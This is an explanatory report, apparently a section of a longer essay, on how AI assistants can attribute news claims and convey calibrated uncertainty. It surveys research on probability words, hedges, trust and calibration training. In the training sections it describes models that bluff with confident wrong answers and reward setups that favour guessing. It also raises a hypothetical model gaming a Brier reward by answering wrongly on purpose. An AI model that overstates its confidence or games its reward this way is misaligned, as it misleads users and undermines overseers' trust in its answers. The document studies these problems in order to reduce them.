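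A hypothetical example shows how the two measurements combine. Suppose readers are 95% confident in any plain statement. Attribution lowers their confidence to 85% for true claims and to 65% for false ones, because the source's name makes some readers suspicious of the false claims. Attribution then raises the Brier score of readers' beliefs, where lower is better, by 0.02 for each true claim and lowers it by 0.48 for each false one. Attributing "settled" claims is therefore worthwhile if more than 4% of them are false. If attribution lowered confidence equally for true and false claims, the threshold would be higher.

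Until somebody runs that experiment, a sensible policy is to link every key claim to its source but name the source in the sentence only when it would affect a reader's judgement. It might do so, for example, when a claim is disputed or surprising, rests on one source, or comes from a source with an interest in it. The assistant should check facts that can change, such as who is pope or which countries belong to NATO, against a recent source before stating them plainly.

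### Before and after

The first three examples below are invented. The fourth corrects the Ground News summary of the Reuters Institute's survey.

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Three newspapers report that the ferry accident killed 40 people. | The coastguard says the ferry accident killed 40 people, according to AFP, whose story all three newspapers carry. |
| Company announcement | A new battery charges in five minutes. | The battery's maker says it charges in five minutes but has published no test results. |
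| Anonymous official | Officials confirmed that the talks have collapsed. | Two officials briefed on the talks told Reuters that they have collapsed. Reuters didn't name the officials, and neither government has commented. |
| Aggregator's summary | According to Ground News, only 4% of people often check a chatbot's sources. | In a Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they often or always click through to the source. The 4% on Ground News includes people who never use chatbots for news. |

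The rewritten versions are longer, which is the main drawback of saying in the text where a claim comes from. The battery example grows by only eight words, but the aggregator example more than doubles in length because it has to correct a figure the user may already have seen. If the user had asked without mentioning the 4%, the first sentence would be enough.

For the headline "An evening walk cures insomnia", the assistant could write:

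"A university study found that people who walk in the evening sleep longer, but it couldn't show that walking was the reason. The claim about curing insomnia comes from the headline, not the researchers."

The sentence names the claim's origin and uses "found" only for what the researchers observed. It mentions the headline because the user asked about it, and omits the agency and the fourteen sites because they added nothing. The assistant can also leave out the university's press release unless the user asks how the claim changed. It should link to the journal's page and note that it read only the abstract.

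## Telling the reader how sure to be

An answer that traces the insomnia headline to an aggregator leaves open whether walking helps people sleep at all. The assistant put that chance at roughly 55% to 85%, and it could convey its uncertainty in four ways:

- **Hedge:** "Walking probably improves sleep."
- **Number:** "There is about a 70% chance that walking improves sleep."
- **Range:** "The chance that walking improves sleep is between 55% and 85%."
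- **Caveat:** "In trials, people who took up walking slept better, but they knew they were in the walking group and rated their own sleep."

Most research on readers compares uncertainty expressed in words with uncertainty expressed in numbers. For news, it matters more whether the assistant gives a reason for its doubt, which only a caveat does.

### What readers think "likely" means

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that agreed the wording, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A senior State Department official had assumed much lower odds. Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the other board members had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

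A CIA survey asked analysts and policy officials what odds they attached to expressions such as "might". The most common answer for "might" in both groups was 50%. If news readers interpret the word the same way, an assistant that writes "an evening walk might cure insomnia" gives them even odds on a claim it rates as less than 5% likely. Intelligence reports may mention remote possibilities less often than news stories do, so ordinary readers could take "might" to mean a lower probability.

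The largest study of probability words such as "very likely" tested those used by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives them fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "very likely" as a probability of 90% to 100%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in which almost 11,000 people, in 17 languages, estimated the probabilities conveyed by sentences from IPCC reports. In all 25 samples, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

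If the real chance is 95% and the reader misunderstands it as 70%, the reader's expected Brier score is 0.06 worse than it could be. Rounding the chance to one of five grades would make the score at most 0.01 worse.

Publishing a glossary doesn't solve the problem. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which readers' estimates differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions even when they had the definitions to hand. Putting the number beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", worked better. In the 17-language survey, it doubled the share of readers who understood the most extreme terms as intended. It also brought readers of different languages closer together, which would help an assistant that answers in many languages. *Lost in translation?* reports that Chinese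 readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's meanings much more than British readers' did.

Another approach is to redefine the words to match everyday use. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that readers understood such definitions better than those of the IPCC or of US and British intelligence. But by Budescu's figures, the share of interpretations that matched the definition rose only from 26% to about 40%. Most readers would still misunderstand a word on its own, so the assistant should add a number when the exact degree of confidence matters.

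Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". Readers took both to mean a chance of about 20%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In a later experiment, giving the chance as 10–33% avoided most of this effect.

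"Unlikely" also drew readers' attention to reasons the event wouldn't happen. That suits a claimed cure for insomnia, which the assistant wants readers to doubt. The word would be a poor choice for a 20% chance that a dam will fail, because people downstream need to prepare for it.

### Separating likelihood from the quality of the evidence

An assistant might give an unchecked rumour a 50% chance of being true, the same chance a fair coin has of landing heads. The coin's probability rests on solid knowledge, but one phone call to check the rumour could change its probability to 5% or 95%. Intelligence agencies and the IPCC therefore describe the quality of the evidence separately from the likelihood.

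Military and intelligence services use the *Admiralty code* to grade a report's source with a letter and its information with a number. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other independent sources) to 5 (probably false). F and 6 mean that nobody can judge the source or the information, respectively. An outdated story about NATO's membership from a usually reliable broadcaster could rate B5. Fourteen copies of an agency story would not earn a 1, because they are not independent sources.

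US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203. It sets seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts may also say how confident they are in the basis for a judgement (for example, "high confidence"), but not in the same sentence as a likelihood.

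The IPCC rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement among sources as low, medium or high. Its authors combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high", and state a likelihood separately if they can quantify one. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An assistant that has no basis for an estimate should likewise say so instead of offering 50%.

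These systems have not produced a common vocabulary:

| Term | Kent | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | not listed | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 0–33% | 20–45% |

A 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. An assistant could adopt either scale, but its readers would not have seen it.

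Confidence labels have caused more trouble than likelihoods. In a paper written around 2019 and released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, reported that agencies defined the levels differently, that most products seemed to default to "moderate", and that senior readers were confused. Likelihood and confidence also overlap. In the paper's example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but has low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because such weak evidence can't support near-certainty. Janzwood makes a similar criticism of the IPCC's system in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noting that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

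Both systems require reasons as well as labels. ICD 203 tells analysts to note the causes of uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and the IPCC asks authors for a "traceable account" of the evidence. A news reader would learn more from one such reason than from the label "moderate confidence". The assistant can distinguish likelihood from evidence without using either system's labels, for example by saying "This is probably true, but it rests on one anonymous official."

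### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Journalists and scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some saw only that number, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

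| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Number only | With a range | With the verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| In the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it. The verbal statement reduced trust in the number by a full point. It also reduced trust in the writers, though by less, and that drop didn't recur in the second experiment.

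Readers had good reason to react differently, because the range showed that the estimate was unlikely to be off by more than 5%, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything. These results show that a vague hedge can make a fairly precise figure seem unreliable. They don't show that verbal hedges are harmful, since some figures do deserve less trust.

Readers paid more attention to whether the text mentioned uncertainty than to how much. When the researchers halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", readers still thought the number was about as uncertain. But even the doubled range was within 10% of the estimate, so wider ranges, like those in early disaster reports, might have had more effect.

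A hedge can be too light for readers to notice. Across the experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that people didn't register uncertainty when the text used only a word such as "estimated" or "about". The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* reports that calling the figure an estimate and giving its range worked best.

Ranges can reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An assistant should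 still give the range when there is one, because leaving it out would hide uncertainty from everyone to keep the trust of a minority.

### "May cause", "linked to" and caveats

Science writers often use "linked to" to signal that a study didn't establish a cause. In four experiments published in 2017, Rachel Adams and colleagues in the Cardiff group asked people how strongly headlines implied that one thing caused another. Readers distinguished "increases" from "can increase", and rated both as stronger than phrases such as "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with". They didn't consistently distinguish among the weaker phrases, although "might cause" describes a possible cause and "associated with" doesn't.

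If a study finds that people who take evening walks sleep longer, a headline linking the two is accurate, but many readers won't realise that walking may have had no effect. The assistant has to add that the study couldn't show whether walking was the reason.

Such a caveat needn't make the answer dull. Bott and colleagues, also from the Cardiff group, reported in 2019 that caveats in science news made readers see findings as more tentative without making the stories less interesting. Journalists don't seem to mind caveats either, since Sumner and colleagues found that press releases containing them got no less coverage.

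### How people respond to hedges from AI

In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. The experiment showed that a hedge can make people rely less on an AI's mistakes, but participants never learned the reason for the uncertainty.

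In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people's reliance on an AI's expressed confidence depends on the language. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on 65% of the answers that expressed strong confidence, with rates from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

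Participants relied even more on plain answers, such as those beginning "The answer is", than on emphatically confident ones. Readers therefore take a plain sentence as a confident one, even if the assistant left out a hedge to stay neutral.

The same people also discounted hedges more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge in Japanese may be weaker evidence of doubt. An assistant that translates "I think" word for word could make readers too confident in one language and too doubtful in another. Giving a reason, such as "only one official has said so", probably works better across languages because it doesn't depend on how often people hedge, though Rathi and colleagues didn't test that.

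Developers can now estimate how readers will interpret a hedge. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how confident 10,000 hedged, AI-written sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. An assistant could run its draft through such a model to estimate whether readers will take "probably" to mean 60% or 80%. But the test used only the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings after the researchers removed outliers, so the model would probably do worse on sentences that people interpret differently.

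### A general hedge or a stated reason

Suppose an assistant writes that walking probably improves sleep and that two governments will probably sign a treaty on Friday. The first claim is uncertain because the trials are weak, and the second because it comes from a single anonymous official. If the assistant gives these reasons as well as writing "probably", the reader can look out for a better trial or an announcement from either government without having to ask again.

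A stated reason for doubt is easier to check than a word like "probably", which readers can't judge from a single claim. If the reason is that participants in the trials knew which group they were in, readers can open the trials and see whether that's true. The reason also shows which part of the claim is in doubt.

The main objection to a caveat is that it leaves readers to judge how much the weakness matters. Businesses exploit this by pointing out real but minor flaws in research that threatens them, as tobacco companies did for decades. An assistant that lists every flaw it finds could make a solid finding look weak without writing anything false.

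More explanation can also make people trust an answer more than they should. Steyvers and colleagues showed in 2025 that people were more confident in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer, even though the extra length brought no gain in accuracy. In another 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, though people relied less on wrong answers when the system also gave sources. Those explanations mostly gave reasons to believe the answer, so a reason for doubt might have the opposite effect. There seems to be no published experiment comparing the effect of a general hedge with that of naming a specific weakness in AI answers about news.

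On present evidence, the best policy is for the assistant to name the one weakness that matters most and indicate how much it matters, as in "Walking probably improves sleep, but the trials relied on people rating their own sleep." This usually adds one clause. "More research is needed" doesn't count as naming a weakness, because it applies to nearly every study.

A general hedge is enough when the doubt is small and explaining it would take longer than it is worth. If the doubt comes from the assistant's own limits, the assistant should say so plainly, as in "I could read only the abstract." Otherwise, the reader may think the researchers were unsure.

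### The case against hedging

Hedges make answers longer and harder to read, especially when writers stack them. Kent calculated that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it likely" means 56%, though the writer almost never intends to lower the odds. "Reports suggest that it may possibly" has the same problem.

Readers may also learn to ignore hedges. Kent worried that analysts would make their readers less attentive by listing many unimportant possibilities. The results from Japanese fit that concern, although speakers of Japanese and English also differ in ways other than how often they hedge.

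Hedging too often makes hedges less informative. Suppose 20% of an assistant's claims are shaky, and it hedges 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. A hedged claim then has a 67% chance of being shaky, and an unhedged claim has a 5% chance. If the assistant hedges everything, every claim has a 20% chance of being shaky, and the hedges don't help the reader tell which ones are.

Writers can also use hedges to avoid committing to anything. No outcome could show that "The talks may collapse" was wrong. Kent complained that analysts used "suggests" and "indicates" without explaining what had led them to their conclusions. He thought an unmodified "reportedly" was the worst case because it gives no assessment of the report.

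The most serious objection is that hedges cast doubt on sound reporting. If reporters have documented a massacre with satellite images, hospital records and dozens of named witnesses, an assistant that says it "allegedly" took place helps the people who deny it. The IPCC's guidance allows authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, and assistants should do the same.

These are strong arguments against routine hedging, but some hedges are still needed because readers would otherwise mistake weak claims for confident ones. Requiring a reason for each hedge would prevent much of the routine hedging, since an assistant that can't name a reason for doubt usually doesn't need to hedge.

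### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. They rank five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score gives the same order. If a hedged answer means 80% and no answer means 50%, the scores are 0, 0.04, 0.25, 0.64 and 1.

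By default, the Model Spec has models express their confidence in ordinary conversational language, without percentages unless the user asks for them. This sounds natural, but the IPCC studies suggest that many readers will misjudge how much certainty the words convey. The rule applies to the model's own confidence, so the model can still report a number from its source, such as the US Geological Survey's 35% probability after the Myanmar earthquake.

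Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when the evidence conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as dishonest, and needless caveats as unhelpful.

So both companies object to hedging too much as well as too little. Their guidelines mainly cover how sure the model is, but with news the doubt is often about the sources. Whether models follow such guidelines depends on how developers train them.

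### Three complete answers

Each example below covers where the claim came from, how others changed it and how likely it is to be true. Like the walking study, the ferry accident and the battery are invented.

**Asked whether an evening walk cures insomnia:**

"No, there's no good evidence for that. The headline is based on a university study that found evening walkers sleep longer, but the study didn't look at insomnia and couldn't show that walking was the reason. I could read only its abstract. Other research suggests that regular walking probably does improve sleep (I'd put the chance at 55% to 85%). The main weakness of that research is that people in the trials knew they were in the walking group and rated their own sleep."

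The answer opens with what the assistant is surest of. It gives the percentage range beside "probably" because readers could misread the word alone. A model that follows OpenAI's default would leave out the percentages unless the user asked for them.

**Asked how many people died in a ferry accident that morning:**

"At least 40 people have died. The coastguard says rescuers have recovered 40 bodies and 60 people are missing, according to an AFP report from 2 p.m. The figure of 100 deaths in some headlines includes the missing. The toll will probably rise as the search continues, and could reach 100 if none of the missing survived. It could go higher if the passenger list is incomplete."

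The assistant is much surer of the minimum toll than of the final one, so it states them in separate sentences. The time of the report matters because the figure may be out of date within an hour.

**Asked whether a new battery really charges in five minutes:**

"Nobody outside the company has shown that it does. In its press release, the maker claims five minutes for charging from 10% to 80%, a range most headlines leave out. The company has published no test results, and I found no independent tests, so I can't usefully estimate how likely the claim is to be true. A test by an outside laboratory would be the best evidence."

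Here the assistant declines to give a probability and explains why. Calling the claim "possible" would add nothing, and "50%" would suggest that it had weighed evidence on both sides.

The ferry answer is the easiest to get wrong in both directions. This version is too strong:

"The ferry accident killed 100 people."

It repeats the headlines' mistake, and readers would take it as a confident statement because it is plain. This one is too weak:

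"Reports suggest that a number of people may have died in a ferry accident, but details remain unconfirmed and the situation is still developing."

Nothing in it is false, but it casts doubt on 40 deaths that the coastguard has confirmed. It also leaves out the 60 missing people, who are the reason the final toll is uncertain.

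## Training models to hedge according to their sources

OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to express as much confidence as the evidence supports, but current models differ widely in how often they bluff. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures how many it answered wrongly instead of saying it didn't know. In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

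These rates are percentages of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 6% of all questions, as does a model that answers 45% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest.

A model can also answer and hedge, but its choice of hedge may tell the reader little. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's underlying confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers didn't contradict the original sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase, such as "I think".

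The model's average confidence when using a phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same set of questions and 0.12 to 0.29 for a different set. Most models' phrases stayed in a similar order from one set to the next, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether these models hedge is a much better guide to their confidence than which hedge they use.

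Liu and Cohan compared hedges with the models' own confidence, while Tao and colleagues compared them with accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. They measured the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between the confidence conveyed and the share of answers that were right. It was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain cut Claude's error to 0.20 but left GPT-5's at 0.47. Both models are now old, but the results show that the same instruction can help one model without helping another.

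### Why training rewards confident wording

Most assistants go through *preference training*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Someone who spends a minute comparing two answers about evening walks and sleep won't have read the trials, so they may choose based on the wording.

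Suppose people who can't check an answer prefer the plain version to the hedged one 60% of the time. Training on their preferences then rewards the assistant for dropping the hedge, whether its answer is 95% or 40% likely to be right. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues that proposes this as one cause of overconfidence. In Rathi and colleagues' own tests, about 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, and its strongly worded answers were only slightly more accurate than its other answers.

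Preference training doesn't harm the calibration of every kind of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the confidence these models stated in words was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and adjusts to earn more reward, can cause the same problem without any human raters. Models trained to reason usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

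### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues have the model give both an answer and a probability that the answer is right. They then subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated probability. An answer stated at 100% earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's real chance of being right.

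The reward needs both terms. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, wouldn't work as the penalty because it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn less on average than a deliberately wrong one.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 trivia questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering required facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples.

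| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Correctness with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy, and calibration on familiar questions became nearly perfect. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Even on familiar questions, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time.

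Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers instead prompted the model trained for correctness to analyse its own uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

This training teaches a model to respond to evidence, because its confidence has to fall when a paragraph is missing. But the researchers didn't make any of the paragraphs unreliable. A model trained this way might detect that the press release about evening walks never mentions insomnia, but the training wouldn't teach it that press releases often overstate causal claims.

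### Rewarding text that helps readers forecast

A single probability doesn't suit an answer with several claims in it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore defined calibration by its effect on readers. A model is *linguistically calibrated* if people who rely on its text make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Their training has two stages, the first covering steps 1 to 3:

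1. The model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request.
2. Another model condenses them into one paragraph and bases its confidence on how often each claim appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, the summary gives that band 90%.
3. The first model learns to write such summaries directly.
4. The researchers turn a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph, and the model writes one.
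5. A third model, standing in for a reader, uses only that paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers.
6. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the right answer. It is −0.1 if the reader gave 90% and −2.3 if the reader gave 10%.

The trained model was Llama 2 7B, which is old and small. Both simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of a version trained on the same data to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The gain also held for science questions and biographies, neither of which the training had covered.

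This objective is appealing for news because it rewards a caveat or an attribution as much as a hedge if it moves the reader's forecast in the right direction. The trained model didn't learn to use these alternatives on its own, though. In a sample biography of a racing-car designer, six of the seven sentences state a degree of confidence ("I estimate with 75% confidence") and none gives a reason for it.

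The models also tended to make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. An assistant reporting a ferry accident could do the same by writing that "several people" died.

### Matching hedges to a level of confidence

Tao and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to hedge by example. They had it answer each of 200 questions ten times and used the agreement among its answers to place its confidence at one of five levels. They gave GPT-5 and other commercial models the right answer and had them phrase it with that level of confidence in many different ways. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting 8,000 pairs of questions and sentences.

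Tao and colleagues used the human ratings they collected only to measure how confident the trained model's answers sounded, not to choose those levels.

The training reduced calibration error from 0.44 to 0.28 on NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions, but only from 0.78 to 0.76 on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions. Telling the untrained model to hedge when uncertain reduced the SimpleQA error further, to 0.72.

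Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model as it is and edit its answers afterwards:

1. Estimate the model's confidence, for example by sampling 20 answers and finding the share that agree with the most common one.
2. Correct that estimate with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known. If answers with 90% agreement are right only 70% of the time, the formula lowers 90% to about 70%.
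3. Look up five hedging phrases that readers take to mean roughly that level of confidence.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those phrases.

The method retrieves phrases rather than evidence, despite its name. When it used agreement among samples as the signal, it cut calibration error by 45% to 59% across three sets of questions, averaged over five models. It did better than asking a model to hedge, and better than giving the rewriting model the target confidence without any suggested phrases, so the phrase list helps. Three small language models stood in for readers. The researchers had checked these models against human ratings, but the gain for real readers could still be smaller.

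Both methods rely on agreement among a model's answers, which is risky for news. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) concludes that agreement is a poor substitute for stated confidence because separate answers often repeat the same error. Yeh and colleagues' correction step may explain why agreement worked better for them. But if an assistant reads the headline "An evening walk cures insomnia" and answers 20 times from that page, all 20 answers could agree even if the claim is false.

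### Teaching a model to use its sources

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to pay attention to labels that mark each document's credibility as high, medium or low, a method they call *credibility-aware generation*. They took about 15,000 existing questions with accompanying documents and labelled each document by how closely it matched the question. They gave GPT-3.5 the labelled documents and the right answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. They then trained the models to produce these explanations.

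One test used 480 multiple-choice news questions. For every genuine article, the model saw three fake ones that GPT-3.5 and another model had written to support a wrong answer. The labels marked genuine articles as high in credibility and fake ones as low.

| Model | Correct without labels | Correct with labels | Correct with labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 32% | 61% |
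| Llama 2 7B | 18% | 21% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 23% | 48% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43% | 28% | not trained |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 41% | not trained |

Putting a credibility label in the prompt isn't enough, since it made the largest Llama model worse. Training helped, but a control experiment suggests that much of the gain in Llama 2 7B didn't depend on training with labels. After ordinary training on the same questions, without labels, the model answered 38% correctly when the test included them. With credibility training, it scored only 6 points higher.

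The test was also easier than reading the news, because the labels showed which articles were fake and the model only had to act on them. Pan and colleagues scored only whether the final answer was right, so a model could pass without telling the reader that most of its sources disagreed.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) studied claims that a model learned in training, for which it has no document to cite. They gave each of 100,000 documents an identifier and trained a small model on the text and identifiers together. They then taught it to answer questions about half the documents and name the source. When tested on the other half, it ranked the right document first for 47% of the questions it answered correctly.

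Getting that result required putting the identifier after every sentence, which made the training text about 80% longer. The documents were invented biographies, and each fact appeared in only one of them. News is harder because many sites may carry copies of the same agency story, and a model that named one of those sites would still miss the origin. A model can also name a source without judging whether it is reliable.

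Later methods mostly use credibility to choose documents before the model writes anything. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each document's relevance by a reliability score for its type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. That can keep a bad source out of an answer, but it doesn't help the assistant describe a doubtful source it has to use, such as the only report of a battery's charging time.

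*CrEst* (2025) needs no hand-written labels because it estimates a document's credibility from how closely the document agrees with the others. The fourteen versions of the walking story would probably raise each other's estimated credibility unless someone removed the copies first.

### Confidence in the answer or in the report

Most of this training doesn't take into account whether a source is credible. For each method, the table shows what determines the level of confidence or the choice of source that the model learns.

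| Method | What the training or correction relies on |
|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | How often the model repeats a claim, then whether the reader's forecast matches a known answer |
| Damani and colleagues | Whether the answer matches a known answer |
| Tao and colleagues | Whether the model's own answers agree |
| Yeh and colleagues | Whether the model's own answers agree, corrected with known answers |
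| Pan and colleagues | How relevant each document is to the question |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Which document contained the fact |

Whether a method measures confidence in the answer or in the report matters a great deal for news, but hardly at all for trivia questions, where the supplied text is usually right. If the known answer comes from the same news article that the model read, the model earns full reward for repeating a false claim with 100% confidence.

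The same gap appears in systems that answer from search results. *AB-RAG* (2026) calculates confidence from the model's certainty, the answer's agreement with the retrieved text, and how cleanly the search separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. A faithful summary of an exaggerated press release could score well on all three measures.

Models don't reliably correct for this themselves, even when the prompt gives a source's reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions, using prompts that suggested an answer and gave the accuracy of its source. On a question with four options, a suggestion from a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance and should have no effect. If the source is never right, the model should rule the suggestion out. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases,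 and a source that was right 1% of the time moved them more than one that was right 5% of the time.

Asking a model to judge its sources has achieved little so far. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting documents, treats every document as equally reliable. In a small trial, its developers had a model assess how trustworthy the documents were before revising its answers, but the model's score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that research on such systems has emphasised accuracy and efficiency and paid too little attention to whether their sources can be trusted.

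### Training data that could close the gap

Source-aware hedging means matching confidence to the quality and independence of the sources. To learn it, a model needs examples where a report can differ from the truth. The first three columns of this table are proposals, and the last lists the closest thing researchers have tested.

| Proposed data | What the model would see | What would decide the right confidence | Nearest tested work |
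|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of a paper, its press release and a news story | The story, sometimes with the release or the paper | Whether the story's claim matches the paper | Programs that detect exaggeration in press releases |
| Stories that somebody later corrected or settled | Only what was available at the time | What turned out to be true | Brier-reward training on trivia |
| One claim with different sourcing | Two versions that differ only in who reported it and how | Whether the difference affects the evidence | Training a small model to ignore repeated text |

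The Cardiff studies could supply the first kind of data, since they cover 1,344 press releases along with the papers and news stories. A developer could give a model the story about evening walks on its own, then with the press release, then with the paper, and the right answer would change each time. With only the story, the model should say it can't tell whether the study tested cause and effect, but with the paper, it should say the study didn't.

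That label covers only whether the story matches the paper. Judging whether the paper is right requires a separate label, which could come from replications such as those Tyner and colleagues attempted.

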